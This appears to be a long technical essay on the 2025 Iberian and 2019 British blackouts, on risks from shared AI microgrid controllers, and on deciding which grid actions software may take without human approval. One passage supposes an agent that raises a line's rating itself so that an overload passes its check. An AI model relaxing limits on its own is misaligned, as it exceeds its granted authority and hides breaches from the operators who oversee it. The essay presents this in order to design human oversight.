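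Small generators also tend to be invisible to the system operator, and their disconnection can worsen the condition that caused it. All of this happened in the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. No AI was involved; the equipment followed fixed settings, and people did much of the switching by hand.

### From oscillation to blackout

More than 50 million people lost electricity at 12:33 p.m. that day. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators. The *Expert Panel Final Report*, published in March 2026, sets out the main sequence of events, and an analysis in the trade magazine POWER supplies many of the figures.

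Solar and wind output was normal for the season that morning, and Spain was exporting about 5 gigawatts, but voltage had been growing more variable since about 9 a.m. Power and voltage then oscillated across the network twice. The first oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08, had a frequency of 0.63 hertz, or one swing every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced it to unstable power electronics in southern Spain, and the Spanish system operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), places the source at a generating plant in Badajoz. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was slower, with one swing every five seconds. It followed a well-known pattern in which distant parts of the European network swing against each other.

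Control-room operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol. They reduced the flow between the two countries, reconnected lines in southern Spain and switched the direct-current link to France to a fixed flow, S&P Global reports. This stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. A high-voltage line behaves partly like a long capacitor, so it supplies reactive power whenever it is live. It also consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of its current. Suppose a line supplies 70 Mvar and, at high load, consumes 80. If the current halves, consumption falls to 20, and the line changes from absorbing a net 10 Mvar to supplying a net 50. Lower exports reduced the current in the lines, and each reconnected line added its own capacitance.

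By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts, which is within limits. It then began to rise again.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output, and small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | About 500 MW and 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
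| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | |

The three large trips add up to 2,010 megawatts. With the earlier reductions, the network lost more than 2.5 gigawatts in about 78 seconds.

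Machines on either side of a link lose synchronism when they no longer turn in step. The power crossing an alternating-current link grows with the angle by which the machines on one side lag those on the other, up to about 90 degrees. Past that point the power shrinks, so the link cannot pull the two sides back together. As Spain lost generation, the Iberian machines fell further behind until they passed this point.

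Automatic schemes in both countries then disconnected customers, as designed. These schemes assume that frequency is falling because there is too little generation, which disconnecting demand corrects. But disconnecting demand also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that such schemes can sometimes make an overvoltage worse. Portugal was without power for up to 12 hours and parts of Spain for up to 16, partly because several attempts to restart regions independently failed.

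### Why each loss raised the voltage

Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps their reactive power (Q) in a constant ratio to their active power (P). The power factor is cos φ, where φ is the angle between voltage and current, and Q = P × tan φ. For example, at a power factor of 0.98, tan φ is about 0.2, so plants producing 500 megawatts absorb about 100 Mvar of reactive power. This absorption holds the voltage down, but it ends when the plants stop producing.

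That is roughly what happened in the first minute of the rise, when large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Suppose a reactance of 16 ohms connects these plants to the rest of the 400-kilovolt network. By the formula for voltage drop, losing 100 Mvar of absorption raises the voltage near them by 16 × 100 / 400, or about 4 kilovolts. A plant that controlled voltage would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose.

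The same invented numbers show when a cascade sustains itself. Each lost megawatt raises the voltage by about 0.008 kilovolts. Suppose another 1,000 megawatts of nearby plants have trip settings spread evenly over 10 kilovolts, and the voltage is at the bottom of that range, so each further kilovolt disconnects 100 megawatts. An initial loss of 100 megawatts then disconnects another 81, which disconnect another 66, and the cascade dies out after a total loss of about 530 megawatts.

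If the settings lie within 5 kilovolts instead, each kilovolt disconnects 200 megawatts. Losing the initial 100 megawatts disconnects another 162, that loss disconnects 264 more, and all 1,000 megawatts are gone after four rounds. Halving the spread of the settings turns a partial loss into a total one. Real networks are more complicated, partly because losing generation also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage further. But the calculation shows why a designer needs to know how closely the settings of different plants cluster, as well as the size of the largest plant.

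### No room between normal and disconnected

Most of Europe runs its 400-kilovolt network between 380 and 420 kilovolts, and Portugal's upper limit is 420. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 on occasion. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. The margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage above which a plant could disconnect was therefore zero for some plants and 5 kilovolts for the others.

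Some plants disconnected even earlier. The panel found overvoltage protection set below the required levels, and some of it acted without the delay that lets a brief spike pass.

According to Modern Power Systems, the Granada transformer tripped while the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, which is acceptable even by the stricter European standard. Its protection measured voltage on the 220-kilovolt side, where several renewable plants shared the connection. A transformer usually adjusts the voltage ratio between its two sides in slow steps, so a fast change can leave the voltage too high on the 220-kilovolt side while the transmission side stays within limits. Because the plants shared a connection, one relay disconnected 355 megawatts from several of them at once, a risk that an inventory listing each plant separately would not have shown.

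The official measure of a voltage violation was too slow for these events. gruizlegal's blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces the passage in which the panel classifies the incident. Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, but the European scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds. Spain therefore had no overvoltage violation under the scale, even though this was Europe's first blackout from overvoltage.

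### Reactors switched by hand

At 12:32 operators were using only about 58 per cent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, the coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage. Reconnecting them took a human decision and a manual command, and the remaining capacity came too late.

Operators had too little time for most control-room actions. The Granada trip came 57 seconds after the voltage began its final rise, and the loss of synchronism followed 22 seconds later.

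Operators had also made more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, mostly on reactors and transmission lines, according to EPRI. The software that checks whether a network is secure typically reruns every five or ten minutes, so operators who switch equipment this often can change the network again before the software has checked their last change. Public reports do not document what software of this kind Red Eléctrica's control room had, or how well it worked.

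Automatic switching would have been much faster, but without a delay the reactors might have switched in and out with every swing of the oscillations. The slower oscillation took five seconds per swing, so a ten-second delay would probably have kept the reactors from responding to either oscillation and still left about 47 seconds before the Granada trip. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but it is less clear whether the idle reactors alone would have provided enough.

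### What nobody could measure

To a control room, a rooftop panel that stops producing looks the same as a house that starts consuming. Net demand on Spain's local networks rose by about 317 megawatts in the last minute before the large trips. Part of the increase came from rooftop solar that disconnected because of high voltage. Higher voltage also makes some appliances draw more power, so the increase cannot be used as a measure of how much rooftop solar was lost.

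Local network operators had no actual production data for generators below one megawatt, according to pv magazine. Two manufacturers of inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels to the network, volunteered combined data from their equipment. In that data, rooftop units tripped more often when transmission voltage rose. This is good evidence of a common cause, but only for those two makes. The panel could not investigate the small units in depth.

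Records from larger plants were incomplete as well. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's caveats that owners of some plants that had tripped before the blackout said they had no fault recordings, and that some clocks were not synchronised closely enough to establish the order of events. Its author wonders how complete the panel's list of causes can be. This doubt matters most for the smaller losses and for why particular plants disconnected. The transmission operators' own measurements show the rising voltage, so the evidence for the main mechanism does not depend on the missing records.

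In July 2021, a wildfire near two transmission lines in southern France led to a split in the European network, and small plants disconnected automatically. New Power's *Wild fire caused European ‘grid split’ event in July* reports that European investigators struggled to establish how much generation had wrongly disconnected. They recommended better monitoring of distributed generation, but much of the same information was missing in Spain four years later.

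### The argument over blame

The panel did not assign liability, so the companies involved still dispute it. Red Eléctrica denies that it failed. It counts at least nine incorrect disconnections of generation, all while the transmission voltage was within its operating limit, and points out that N-1 protects against only one failure. It also blames conventional power stations for absorbing too little reactive power, and cites simulations by panel members from outside the company in which the blackout does not happen if those stations absorb more.

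The panel's findings support part of this. Under Spanish rules, a conventional generator's reactive output was supposed to match its reference value at least 75 per cent of the time, and several large generators missed this target. But the rules did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond to a change in voltage, and they set no financial consequence for missing the target.

EPRI wrote its review before the panel's final report, with funding from Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's largest generating companies. It describes a chronic problem with voltage control in the Spanish network. EPRI found that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled on the day of the blackout than on any other day recorded in 2025. One generator had become unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica had not replaced it. EPRI states that it offers no opinion on liability. Its sponsors have an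 obvious interest in this account, but anyone with the schedules can check the figures.

Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, in an analysis from Comillas university in Madrid, also found too few conventional machines in the right places. They measured inertia, the energy stored in rotating machines relative to the size of the system, at 1.3 seconds in southern Spain and 1.84 in the centre, below the 2 seconds that ENTSO-E recommends. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with Europe's. This is consistent with the Comillas analysis, which uses inertia mainly to show where the machines that could control voltage were running.

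Red Eléctrica's point about nine failures is weaker than it sounds, because nine plants that disconnect due to the same high voltage are closer to one failure than to nine. N-1 gives no protection if planners count them separately. In an earlier account, published that June, Red Eléctrica (2025) states that it always assumes in its daily calculations that every generator follows the rules. Yet generators in Spain had fallen short of their expected reactive power before, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The control room also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power it required and the amount it received. Generators had a duty to set their protection correctly, but an operator whose plans depend on that duty has to check that they have done so.

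Some commentators blamed renewable energy itself, but Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said the problem was voltage control, "regardless of the type of generation", according to Science Media Centre Spain. Industry associations said in a statement carried by Strategic Energy that Spanish law had not allowed renewable plants to take part in voltage control. EPRI (2025) noted that the rules had required the plants to have this capability for many years, but that nobody had used it. Both statements can be true, in which case usable equipment sat idle because the law did not allow plants to use it. Spain changed the rule in June 2025, six weeks after the blackout.

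### What the panel recommended

The panel's recommendations cover voltage control, oscillations, disconnections, defence plans and restoration. On voltage, the panel says system operators should keep enough fast-acting reactive power in reserve to handle a rapid rise, and set alarms to warn of one. It says plants should move from a fixed power factor to active voltage control, and every country should keep voltage between 380 and 420 kilovolts. It also asks operators to study automatic reactor switching and consider a common European approach.

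To address disconnections, the panel recommends that network companies check the protection settings of generators and the transformers that connect them, including the delay before each device acts. It says small generators should be able to stay connected at higher voltages. It also wants defence plans that can respond to fast voltage changes, better monitoring and damping of oscillations, and standard rules for collecting data after an incident.

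Red Eléctrica says that many of these measures are already in place or under way in Spain. Changing the settings on existing rooftop inverters looks like the hardest part. An inspector can telephone the owner of a large plant, but nobody can visit every roof, and stricter standards for new equipment normally do not change what is already installed.

### Lightning in Britain

Small generators in Great Britain had disconnected together six years earlier, also without any AI involved. At 4:52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protection systems cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, and the line was back in service about 20 seconds later, according to the technical report by National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor. But about 150 megawatts of small generation disconnected at the moment of the strike. The Hornsea offshore wind farm also cut its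 output by 737 megawatts, which Utility Week attributes to faulty voltage-control software, and the Little Barford gas-fired power station lost generation.

The small generators had loss-of-mains protection, which is meant to shut down a piece of the local network that has become separated from the rest, so that it does not stay live when engineers believe it is dead. One type, vector shift protection, reacts to a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage wave. Separation causes such a jump, but so does a lightning fault many kilometres away. National Grid ESO had expected to lose some generation this way.

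The other type of relay reacts to how fast frequency changes. In the illustrative 50-hertz network described earlier, losing a one-gigawatt station made frequency fall by about 0.17 hertz per second. A relay set at 0.125 hertz per second would disconnect its generator, even though the network had not split. If such disconnections removed another 200 megawatts, frequency would fall at 0.2 hertz per second, and relays with slightly higher settings would disconnect their generators too. This feedback resembles the Spanish one, but acts through frequency instead of voltage.

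Britain lost 1,878 megawatts of generation in all, and automatic relays cut off 931 megawatts of demand, according to NERC's *Single Phase Fault Precipitates Loss of Generation and Load* (2020). Ofgem, the British energy regulator, found in its *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage* that these cuts disrupted supply to more than one million consumers. The lost generation was close to the 2,010 megawatts lost in the three large Spanish trips, but the rest of Britain kept its power. One important reason is that Britain was short of generation, which cutting demand helps to correct, whereas in Spain cutting demand could not bring the voltage down.

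The estimates for small generators are uncertain here too. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* explains that the local network companies still lacked detailed monitoring of these generators many years after they began connecting in large numbers. Utility Week reports Ofgem's finding that some generators may have broken rules requiring them to recalibrate their protection. A programme to replace the oversensitive settings already existed. After the blackout, E3C, a government and industry committee on energy emergencies, decided to review the programme's timetable and consider widening the programme.

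### What AI controllers could add

A microgrid is a local network with its own generation, and usually a battery, that can disconnect from the main network and run alone. A factory, a hospital or a village might have one. Neither blackout involved AI, so any claim about AI controllers in microgrids is an inference from how simpler equipment behaved, but the inference is fairly direct.

Suppose 4,000 microgrids with the same learned controller each export half a megawatt. If the controller has learned to disconnect when the voltage is unusual, the network could lose 2,000 megawatts at once, about as much as in the three Spanish trips. At a fixed power factor of 0.98, it would also lose about 400 Mvar of reactive power absorption. Disconnecting might be sensible for each site, since running alone is often a microgrid's safe state. A test on one hospital's microgrid would show that the hospital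 kept its power, but not what happens to the network when all 4,000 disconnect together.

Shared information can synchronise controllers even when their settings differ. The panel warned about solar plants that cut their output quickly after prices turn negative, which can disturb the voltage as much as switching a piece of equipment. A controller that minimises a site's costs is likely to react to the new price within seconds. An export limit that changes for thousands of sites in the same minute could have the same effect. Limits on how fast output may change and small random delays would help, provided they do not slow down protection.

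Inspecting a learned controller is also harder than inspecting a relay. An engineer can read a relay's trip voltage and compare it with the rule, as the panel did in Spain. A neural network may have no single number to read, so the engineer has to test it under many conditions to find the voltage at which it disconnects. An overnight software update can then make the result obsolete at every site at once.

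AI controllers could also remove some of Spain's weaknesses by regulating voltage where the small generators are and keeping accurately timed records of what they did and why. Buying controllers from several suppliers would reduce the risk of them failing together, but only if the suppliers do not share a model or a data feed.

A designer should therefore treat all the sites that share a controller version, a data feed or a command channel as one generator. The designer should add up their active and reactive power and remove both from a simulation of the network, along with the rooftop solar and other equipment that would then disconnect. If the network can survive a sudden loss of only 1,000 megawatts, no more than 2,000 of the half-megawatt sites should run the same version, and fewer if their loss would disconnect other equipment. The system operator needs a register of the software each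 site is running to enforce this cap.

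## Deciding what may act without a person's approval

Capping the number of sites that run one controller version limits the damage from a shared mistake, but it does not settle what each controller may do unsupervised. A designer has to settle that action by action, because software that can safely switch a reactor may be a poor judge of which town to cut off. There are four arrangements to choose from:

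- Automatic with no approval: the controller acts and then reports what it did.
- Automatic with a chance to veto: the controller announces an action, waits for a set time and goes ahead unless someone stops it.
- Proposed for approval: the controller waits until a person agrees, then carries out the action itself.
- Advice only: the software recommends an action, and a person who agrees carries it out with the ordinary controls.

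If nobody responds, an action subject to veto goes ahead, but one that needs approval does not. The choice between veto and approval therefore depends on whether a wrong action or a missed one would do more harm.

### Degrees of automation

These arrangements come from a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells anyone. A grid controller that acts alone should stay at level 7, where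 it always reports its actions, because an operator who does not know that a breaker has opened may misread what happens next.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. A program that sorts alarms, for example, may automate the gathering and analysis almost completely and leave the choice and the action to a person. They proposed judging a design first by its effects on the people who use it, including their workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

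The scales are more useful as a vocabulary than as a way to predict what operators on a shift will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, accept that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match real-life observations.

A level also doesn't specify how much equipment a controller can operate. A controller at level 7 might be able to switch only a single reactor, or to open any line in the country. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) instead describe autonomy along six dimensions: the scope of the actions, the authority to commit to them, their speed, how they can be overridden, how tight the limits are, and how much one action changes what is possible later. They argue that a system needs more explicit structure as it gains autonomy, and that each extension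 of its authority needs a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named person to refer problems to.

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations uses a shorter list: active control, co-pilot and decision support. Decision support corresponds to advice only, and a co-pilot works alongside the control-room operator. Active control could mean acting with or without a human veto, so a designer who uses NERC's terms still has to specify which.

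### Three tests

Whether software may take an action without a person's approval depends on how much time there is, whether anyone can reverse a mistake, and how much the decision requires knowledge the software lacks.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, published in August, propose almost the same tests for AI agents, programs that accept a goal and work out the steps themselves. Their criteria are how much information the decision needs from different parts of the system, how physically irreversible an error is, and how much time a person has to react. The paper is a conceptual framework with no field trial, and its authors note that the few existing prototypes act only on simulators. It is still useful because it applies the criteria to particular tasks:

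| Task | Part played by a person |
|---|---|
| Protection and the fastest frequency control | Agents stay out entirely |
| Automatic voltage control, battery scheduling | Sets the permitted range and steps in when the system leaves it |
| Rescheduling generation during the day | Approves at checkpoints |
| Day-ahead plans, maintenance outages | Approves every plan |
| Deals with groups of small generators | Audits afterwards |

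The last row is hard to reconcile with their criteria. They allow only an audit because nobody can withdraw a signed commitment, but under their irreversibility criterion, that is a reason to have a person approve the commitment before it is signed. They do propose a quota on commitments, which would at least cap the loss.

The first test is time, because a lack of it can rule out human approval. If harm will occur before a person can read a proposal, the choice is between automatic action and no action.

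Whether an action can be reversed often depends on its direction. Closing a fuel valve by mistake loses some output and requires a restart, but opening one by mistake can fill a room with gas. The permission should therefore name the direction, because "operate valve 7" would allow both.

Reversible steps can also add up to a change that nobody can reverse in time. Suppose a full battery holds 400 megawatt-hours and a controller discharges it at 100 megawatts, renewing the decision every five minutes. Each step uses about 8 megawatt-hours, which the battery could soon recover. After 48 steps the battery is empty, perhaps just as the evening peak begins. A sensible permission would let the controller discharge the battery to, say, 150 megawatt-hours and require approval below that.

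A designer can find out what the software doesn't know by asking experienced control-room operators what would change their minds about an action, then checking which of those facts reach the software as data. In the example of the overloaded line, the software had no data about the wildfire under line B. Engineers can write some missing facts into the controller's rules in advance, such as which circuits feed gas compressors. Operators learn others by telephone during a shift, and a decision that depends on those needs a person if there is time to involve one.

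An agent may lack the authority to act, as well as the knowledge. Sometimes no solution satisfies every limit, and someone has to choose which one to relax. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent that relaxes a limit by itself is using authority nobody gave it. The breach may also go unnoticed. If an agent raises the rating of line C from 300 to 330 megawatts to avoid cutting off customers, a flow above the original rating could pass a check against the new one. Any change to a limit should therefore need approval, even when the action that follows from it would not.

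### Adding up the time

For a person to make a difference, five periods have to fit within the time budget:

detect + understand + decide + act + wait for the effect < time budget

Take line C again, which can carry its overload for 20 minutes. Suppose the alarm takes half a minute to appear, and the control-room operator needs four minutes to understand the controller's proposal and decide on it. Instructions take another minute to reach the power stations. If the stations can shift 20 megawatts a minute, the required 130 megawatts take 6.5 minutes. The total is 12 minutes, which leaves eight to spare. (This is slightly pessimistic, because the load on C falls while the generators are moving.)

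Designers easily forget the wait for an action to take effect, which is more than half of the total time here and would not be shortened by a faster computer. Understanding the situation can be the longest step when the readings conflict, as they did at Callide, where 33 minutes were not enough.

The same four-minute review would have taken too long in Spain, where operators switched reactors by hand and had less than a minute before the first large trip.

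Large consumers can act even faster. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports events in which more than 1,000 megawatts of computing demand left the North American network within seconds. With no response, the illustrative network described earlier would leave its legal frequency band in about three seconds. NERC issued its highest level of alert about such loads in May 2026. It had observed drops and oscillations that left "little or no room for real-time responses", according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that works with NERC.

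A response with a veto period must pass the same timing calculation, and the period must also be long enough for someone to understand the action and decide whether to stop it. A five-minute veto period on the shift of generation for line C would meet both conditions, since the whole response would take 13 minutes. If an action takes four minutes to understand but the veto period is only 15 seconds, the action is effectively automatic, and its designer should assess it that way.

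### When proposals arrive faster than people can read them

The calculation above assumes that the operator starts reading at once. Suppose instead that a controller sends one person 12 proposals an hour, and each takes four minutes to review. The reviews take 48 minutes, which leaves 12 minutes an hour for everything else. At 20 proposals an hour, the person could review only 15, and the backlog would grow by five every hour.

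Delays become serious well before that point because proposals arrive at uneven intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly four minutes to review, the average wait before a review begins is ρ × 4 / (2 × (1 − ρ)) minutes, where ρ is the share of the person's time spent on reviews.

| Proposals an hour | Share of one person's time | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 1.3 minutes |
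| 12 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 20 | 133% | Grows without limit |

At 12 proposals an hour, the average wait equals the eight minutes that line C had to spare, so any proposal that waits longer than average comes too late. Real waits are probably longer than random arrivals would produce, since one fault can set off a dozen proposals at once. Putting urgent proposals first helps, but the ranking program then determines which ones a person sees in time, so it needs testing too.

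Zhang and colleagues argue that when generation schedules change every 15 minutes, a person who has to approve every cycle must digest each new schedule and act on it before the next one arrives. They expect renewable generation to make rescheduling more frequent, and they argue that the number of licensed staff cannot grow in proportion. They conclude that the person should approve at selected checkpoints.

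They give no measurements, and the argument depends heavily on how many decisions each cycle contains. One four-minute decision every 15 minutes is comfortable. Three per cycle make 12 an hour, which fill 80 per cent of a person's time, and five make 20 an hour, which is impossible because they would take 80 minutes. A system operator can find out which case applies by running a trial, including a stormy day, in which the software cannot act, and counting its proposals.

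Adding a second reviewer would shorten the queue, provided the two do not approve conflicting actions. At 20 proposals an hour, reviewing would take up 67 per cent of each person's time. Cutting each review to two minutes would reduce a single reviewer's workload to the same level, but it encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes.

A better remedy is to stop requesting approval for each action that does not need a person's judgment. Suppose 14 of the 20 proposals are small reactor and battery adjustments that pass the three tests. If a person approves a permitted range for these adjustments at the start of the shift, only six proposals an hour still need individual approval, and the average wait falls to 1.3 minutes.

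### The case for keeping a person in charge

NERC's white paper gives the control-room operator the final say. This fits how North America assigns responsibility, since the people who run its transmission network need a NERC certificate and have the authority to act on their own judgement. NERC's guideline of May 2026 covers large consumers, not AI controllers, and does not change who has the final say. The guideline is voluntary, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026).

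Texas RE, another of the regional bodies, takes a similar view. In an industry presentation, *Artificial Intelligence*, Dziho (2026) describes AI as a tool that does not replace engineers or operators, and has an operator review each prediction before a decision is made. His demonstration also shows the limits of such a review. He trained a model to label points in a 180-point distribution network as normal or at risk of abnormal voltage. In the test, it found 16 of the 21 points at risk and raised two false alarms among 24 normal ones. An operator who checks the 18 warnings can reject the two false ones but will not see the five at-risk points that the model missed. The model was a teaching example based on a single snapshot of the network, so its error rate does not carry over to working products, but the same gap exists in any system that shows people only what it has flagged.

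Security agencies are wary of AI that acts directly on equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers the computers that control physical equipment. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, citing safety and latency. The safety concern is that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies also judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

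Latency here means the AI itself may respond too slowly for the equipment. That is a good reason to keep it out of fast control loops, but adding a person would slow the response further. The guidance is voluntary, and its word "limit" is weaker than "forbid". CISA and its partners even list small trained models inside local controllers among the established and potential uses of AI, for jobs such as balancing loads and maintaining a safe state.

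An opinion post on Energy Central in February 2026 takes the strictest position, that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the main North American grid. Its author argues that nobody can definitively audit a language model, or be sure a fault in one will not return in a slightly different form. The argument is strong for language models but weaker for a small neural network with fixed parameters, because engineers can give it the same inputs repeatedly and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish a fixed model, which people can review, test and seal before it enters service, from an agent, whose behaviour depends on what it has just read and which tools it has.

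### The case for automatic voltage control

Engineers who want fast voltage control to be automatic base their argument on the time available to respond. The Iberian panel called for studies of automatic reactor switching, which fits this reasoning. Zhang and colleagues likewise classify automatic voltage control as a task in which a person sets the range but does not approve each step.

The pressure extends beyond voltage. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) says that ageing equipment and distributed generation demand faster decisions than traditional methods were designed for. It also says that 95 per cent of organisations across various industries report little or no measurable return on their AI investments. The need for faster decisions is therefore a good reason to automate, but a much weaker reason to use AI.

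### How far these positions conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once the actions are in order of speed.

Nobody proposes that a person approve actions taken within the first second. Zhang and colleagues also exclude AI agents from this period, because protection has to behave identically every time and pass standard tests. People still have the final say, as NERC wants, but they exercise it months earlier, when engineers choose the settings.

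When an action is needed within about a second to a few minutes, a person usually can't approve it in time, so it has to be automatic. A reactor that switches in after the voltage has stayed above a set value for ten seconds is fast enough for the voltage engineers and needs no AI. The agencies wrote their guidance mainly for machine learning, although they say that owners may apply it to simpler automation too. The need for speed conflicts with that guidance when someone wants a learned controller to do the switching.

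Fixed rules should be the default in that range. The agencies advise owners to check whether an established method meets their needs before they turn to AI, and for a single reactor it probably does. It may not be enough for coordinating hundreds of devices. In that case, the learned software could recommend new voltage targets every 15 minutes for a person to approve, while simple regulators make the fast adjustments needed to hold the voltage to those targets. If the software stops, the regulators keep using the last approved targets.

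When a decision can wait between a few minutes and an hour, a person has time to review it, and the dispute is about workload. NERC's position works at six proposals an hour but fails at 20. When a decision can wait for days, the positions barely conflict, because even the Energy Central post does not object to AI that leaves control with people.

### Seven actions sorted

The table applies the three tests to seven actions. The times are typical values or come from the examples above, and a designer would replace them with figures for the actual network.

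| Action | Time for a person | Reversing a mistake | Facts the software may lack | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a reactor to correct voltage | Under a minute in a fast rise | Switch it back | Few | Automatic, by a fixed rule with a limit on how often it switches |
| Shift output between running generators | About 20 minutes for line C | Shift it back within minutes | Faults that a plant has not yet reported | Automatic with a five-minute veto |
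| Open an overloaded line | About 20 minutes for line C | Close it within seconds, unless another line fails first | Wildfires, repair crews | Proposed for approval |
| Cut off customers while frequency is collapsing | Seconds | Restore supply later, though some harm may be permanent | Which circuits serve hospitals or gas plants | Automatic, by relays on circuits that planners chose beforehand |
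| Cut off customers in turn during a shortage | Minutes | Restore supply later, though some harm may be permanent | Vulnerable people, the state of the fuel supply | Proposed for approval, with a deadline |
| Close a fuel valve after a gas alarm | Under a minute in a small room | Inspect and restart, perhaps over hours | None that should delay it | Automatic, by the plant's own safety system |
| Take a line out of service for maintenance next month | Days | Change the plan | Many | Advice only |

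Cutting off customers during a shortage is the hardest action to classify. It can kill people in freezing weather, and choosing whom to disconnect requires information that no grid model contains, so a person should approve it. But getting no answer could do more harm than a poor choice. In the Texas freeze, operators at one point had nine minutes to avert a wider collapse, and a four-minute review would have finished in time only if it were handled before everything else in the queue. A reasonable compromise is to require approval until a fixed deadline. If nobody has answered by then, the controller cuts off one small block of customers that planners have chosen in advance, and requests approval again before cutting off any more.

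Permission to take an action in the table does not include permission to reverse it. After a gas alarm, a person at the site should confirm that the gas has gone before anyone reopens the valve. Restoring power to customers also needs approval if there may be gas in their homes, as there was in the Merrimack Valley.

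## Writing operating limits a controller can be held to

A controller that is allowed to act without approval still needs limits, and each one must be precise enough for a computer to check and an engineer to test. "Do not overload line A" is too vague because it leaves open what counts as an overload, how long one may last, and whether line A must also avoid overload if a neighbouring line fails.

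### From damage to a number

Engineers start from the value at which equipment suffers damage or the network becomes unstable. They subtract what the worst single contingency would add, then an allowance for errors in measurements and forecasts:

operating limit = harmful value − effect of the worst contingency − allowance for error

An invented network includes two lines, A and B, which are not the pair in the earlier examples. Line A may carry 1,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA) in an emergency. The limit is in MVA, which combines active and reactive power, because both add to the current that heats the line. Line B is carrying 700 MVA. If B trips, half of its flow moves to A and the rest takes other routes, so A gains 350 MVA. Line A may therefore carry up to 650 MVA before the trip, or 600 MVA with a 50 MVA margin.

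The margin should be the sum of identifiable errors. The meter might read 10 MVA low, the share that moves to A might be 53 per cent instead of 50, which adds 21 MVA, and demand might rise by 19 MVA before the next check. Adding these gives a margin of 50 MVA, which is safer than the 30 MVA given by the square root of the sum of their squares. The smaller margin assumes that the errors are independent and so will rarely all be at their worst together. But a controller that minimises cost may hold A right at its limit for hours, which gives a bad combination of errors more time to coincide with a trip.

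The 600 MVA limit also works only while B carries 700 or less. If the controller raises B to 900 and leaves A at 600, it obeys the limit, but A would carry 1,050 after B tripped. A better rule covers both lines:

flow on A + 0.5 × flow on B ≤ 950 MVA

The 0.5 depends on which other lines are in service. If one of them is out for repair and losing B would move 70 per cent of its flow to A, then A may carry only 460 MVA while B carries 700. The controller therefore needs a new rule after every switching action, including its own. It also needs a similar rule for the loss of line A.

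### Thermal, voltage and stability limits

Thermal limits depend on time because metal heats slowly. LaForest and Howell (2023), in *Establishing and Communicating System Operating Limits*, describe equipment that can carry 800 MVA continuously, 900 for four hours and 950 for 15 minutes. If a contingency would push the flow above 900 MVA, operators would have 15 minutes to bring it back down. If their plan takes longer, they may have to reduce the flow before anything fails.

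The usable rating therefore depends on the speed of the response. Suppose detection, decision and instructions take 5.5 minutes, as they did for the overloaded line C. Power stations then shift 20 megawatts of output a minute, which lowers the flow on this line by only a quarter as much, or 5 megawatts a minute. Reducing the flow from 940 to 900 megawatts takes 13.5 minutes in total, just within the 15 minutes the rating allows. Reducing it from 950 takes 15.5 minutes, which is too long.

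Some lines sag too close to the ground before heat damages the metal, so El Paso Electric's *Methodology for Determining System Operating Limits for the Planning Horizon* (2021) lists sag ratings separately from thermal ones, and the stricter of the two applies.

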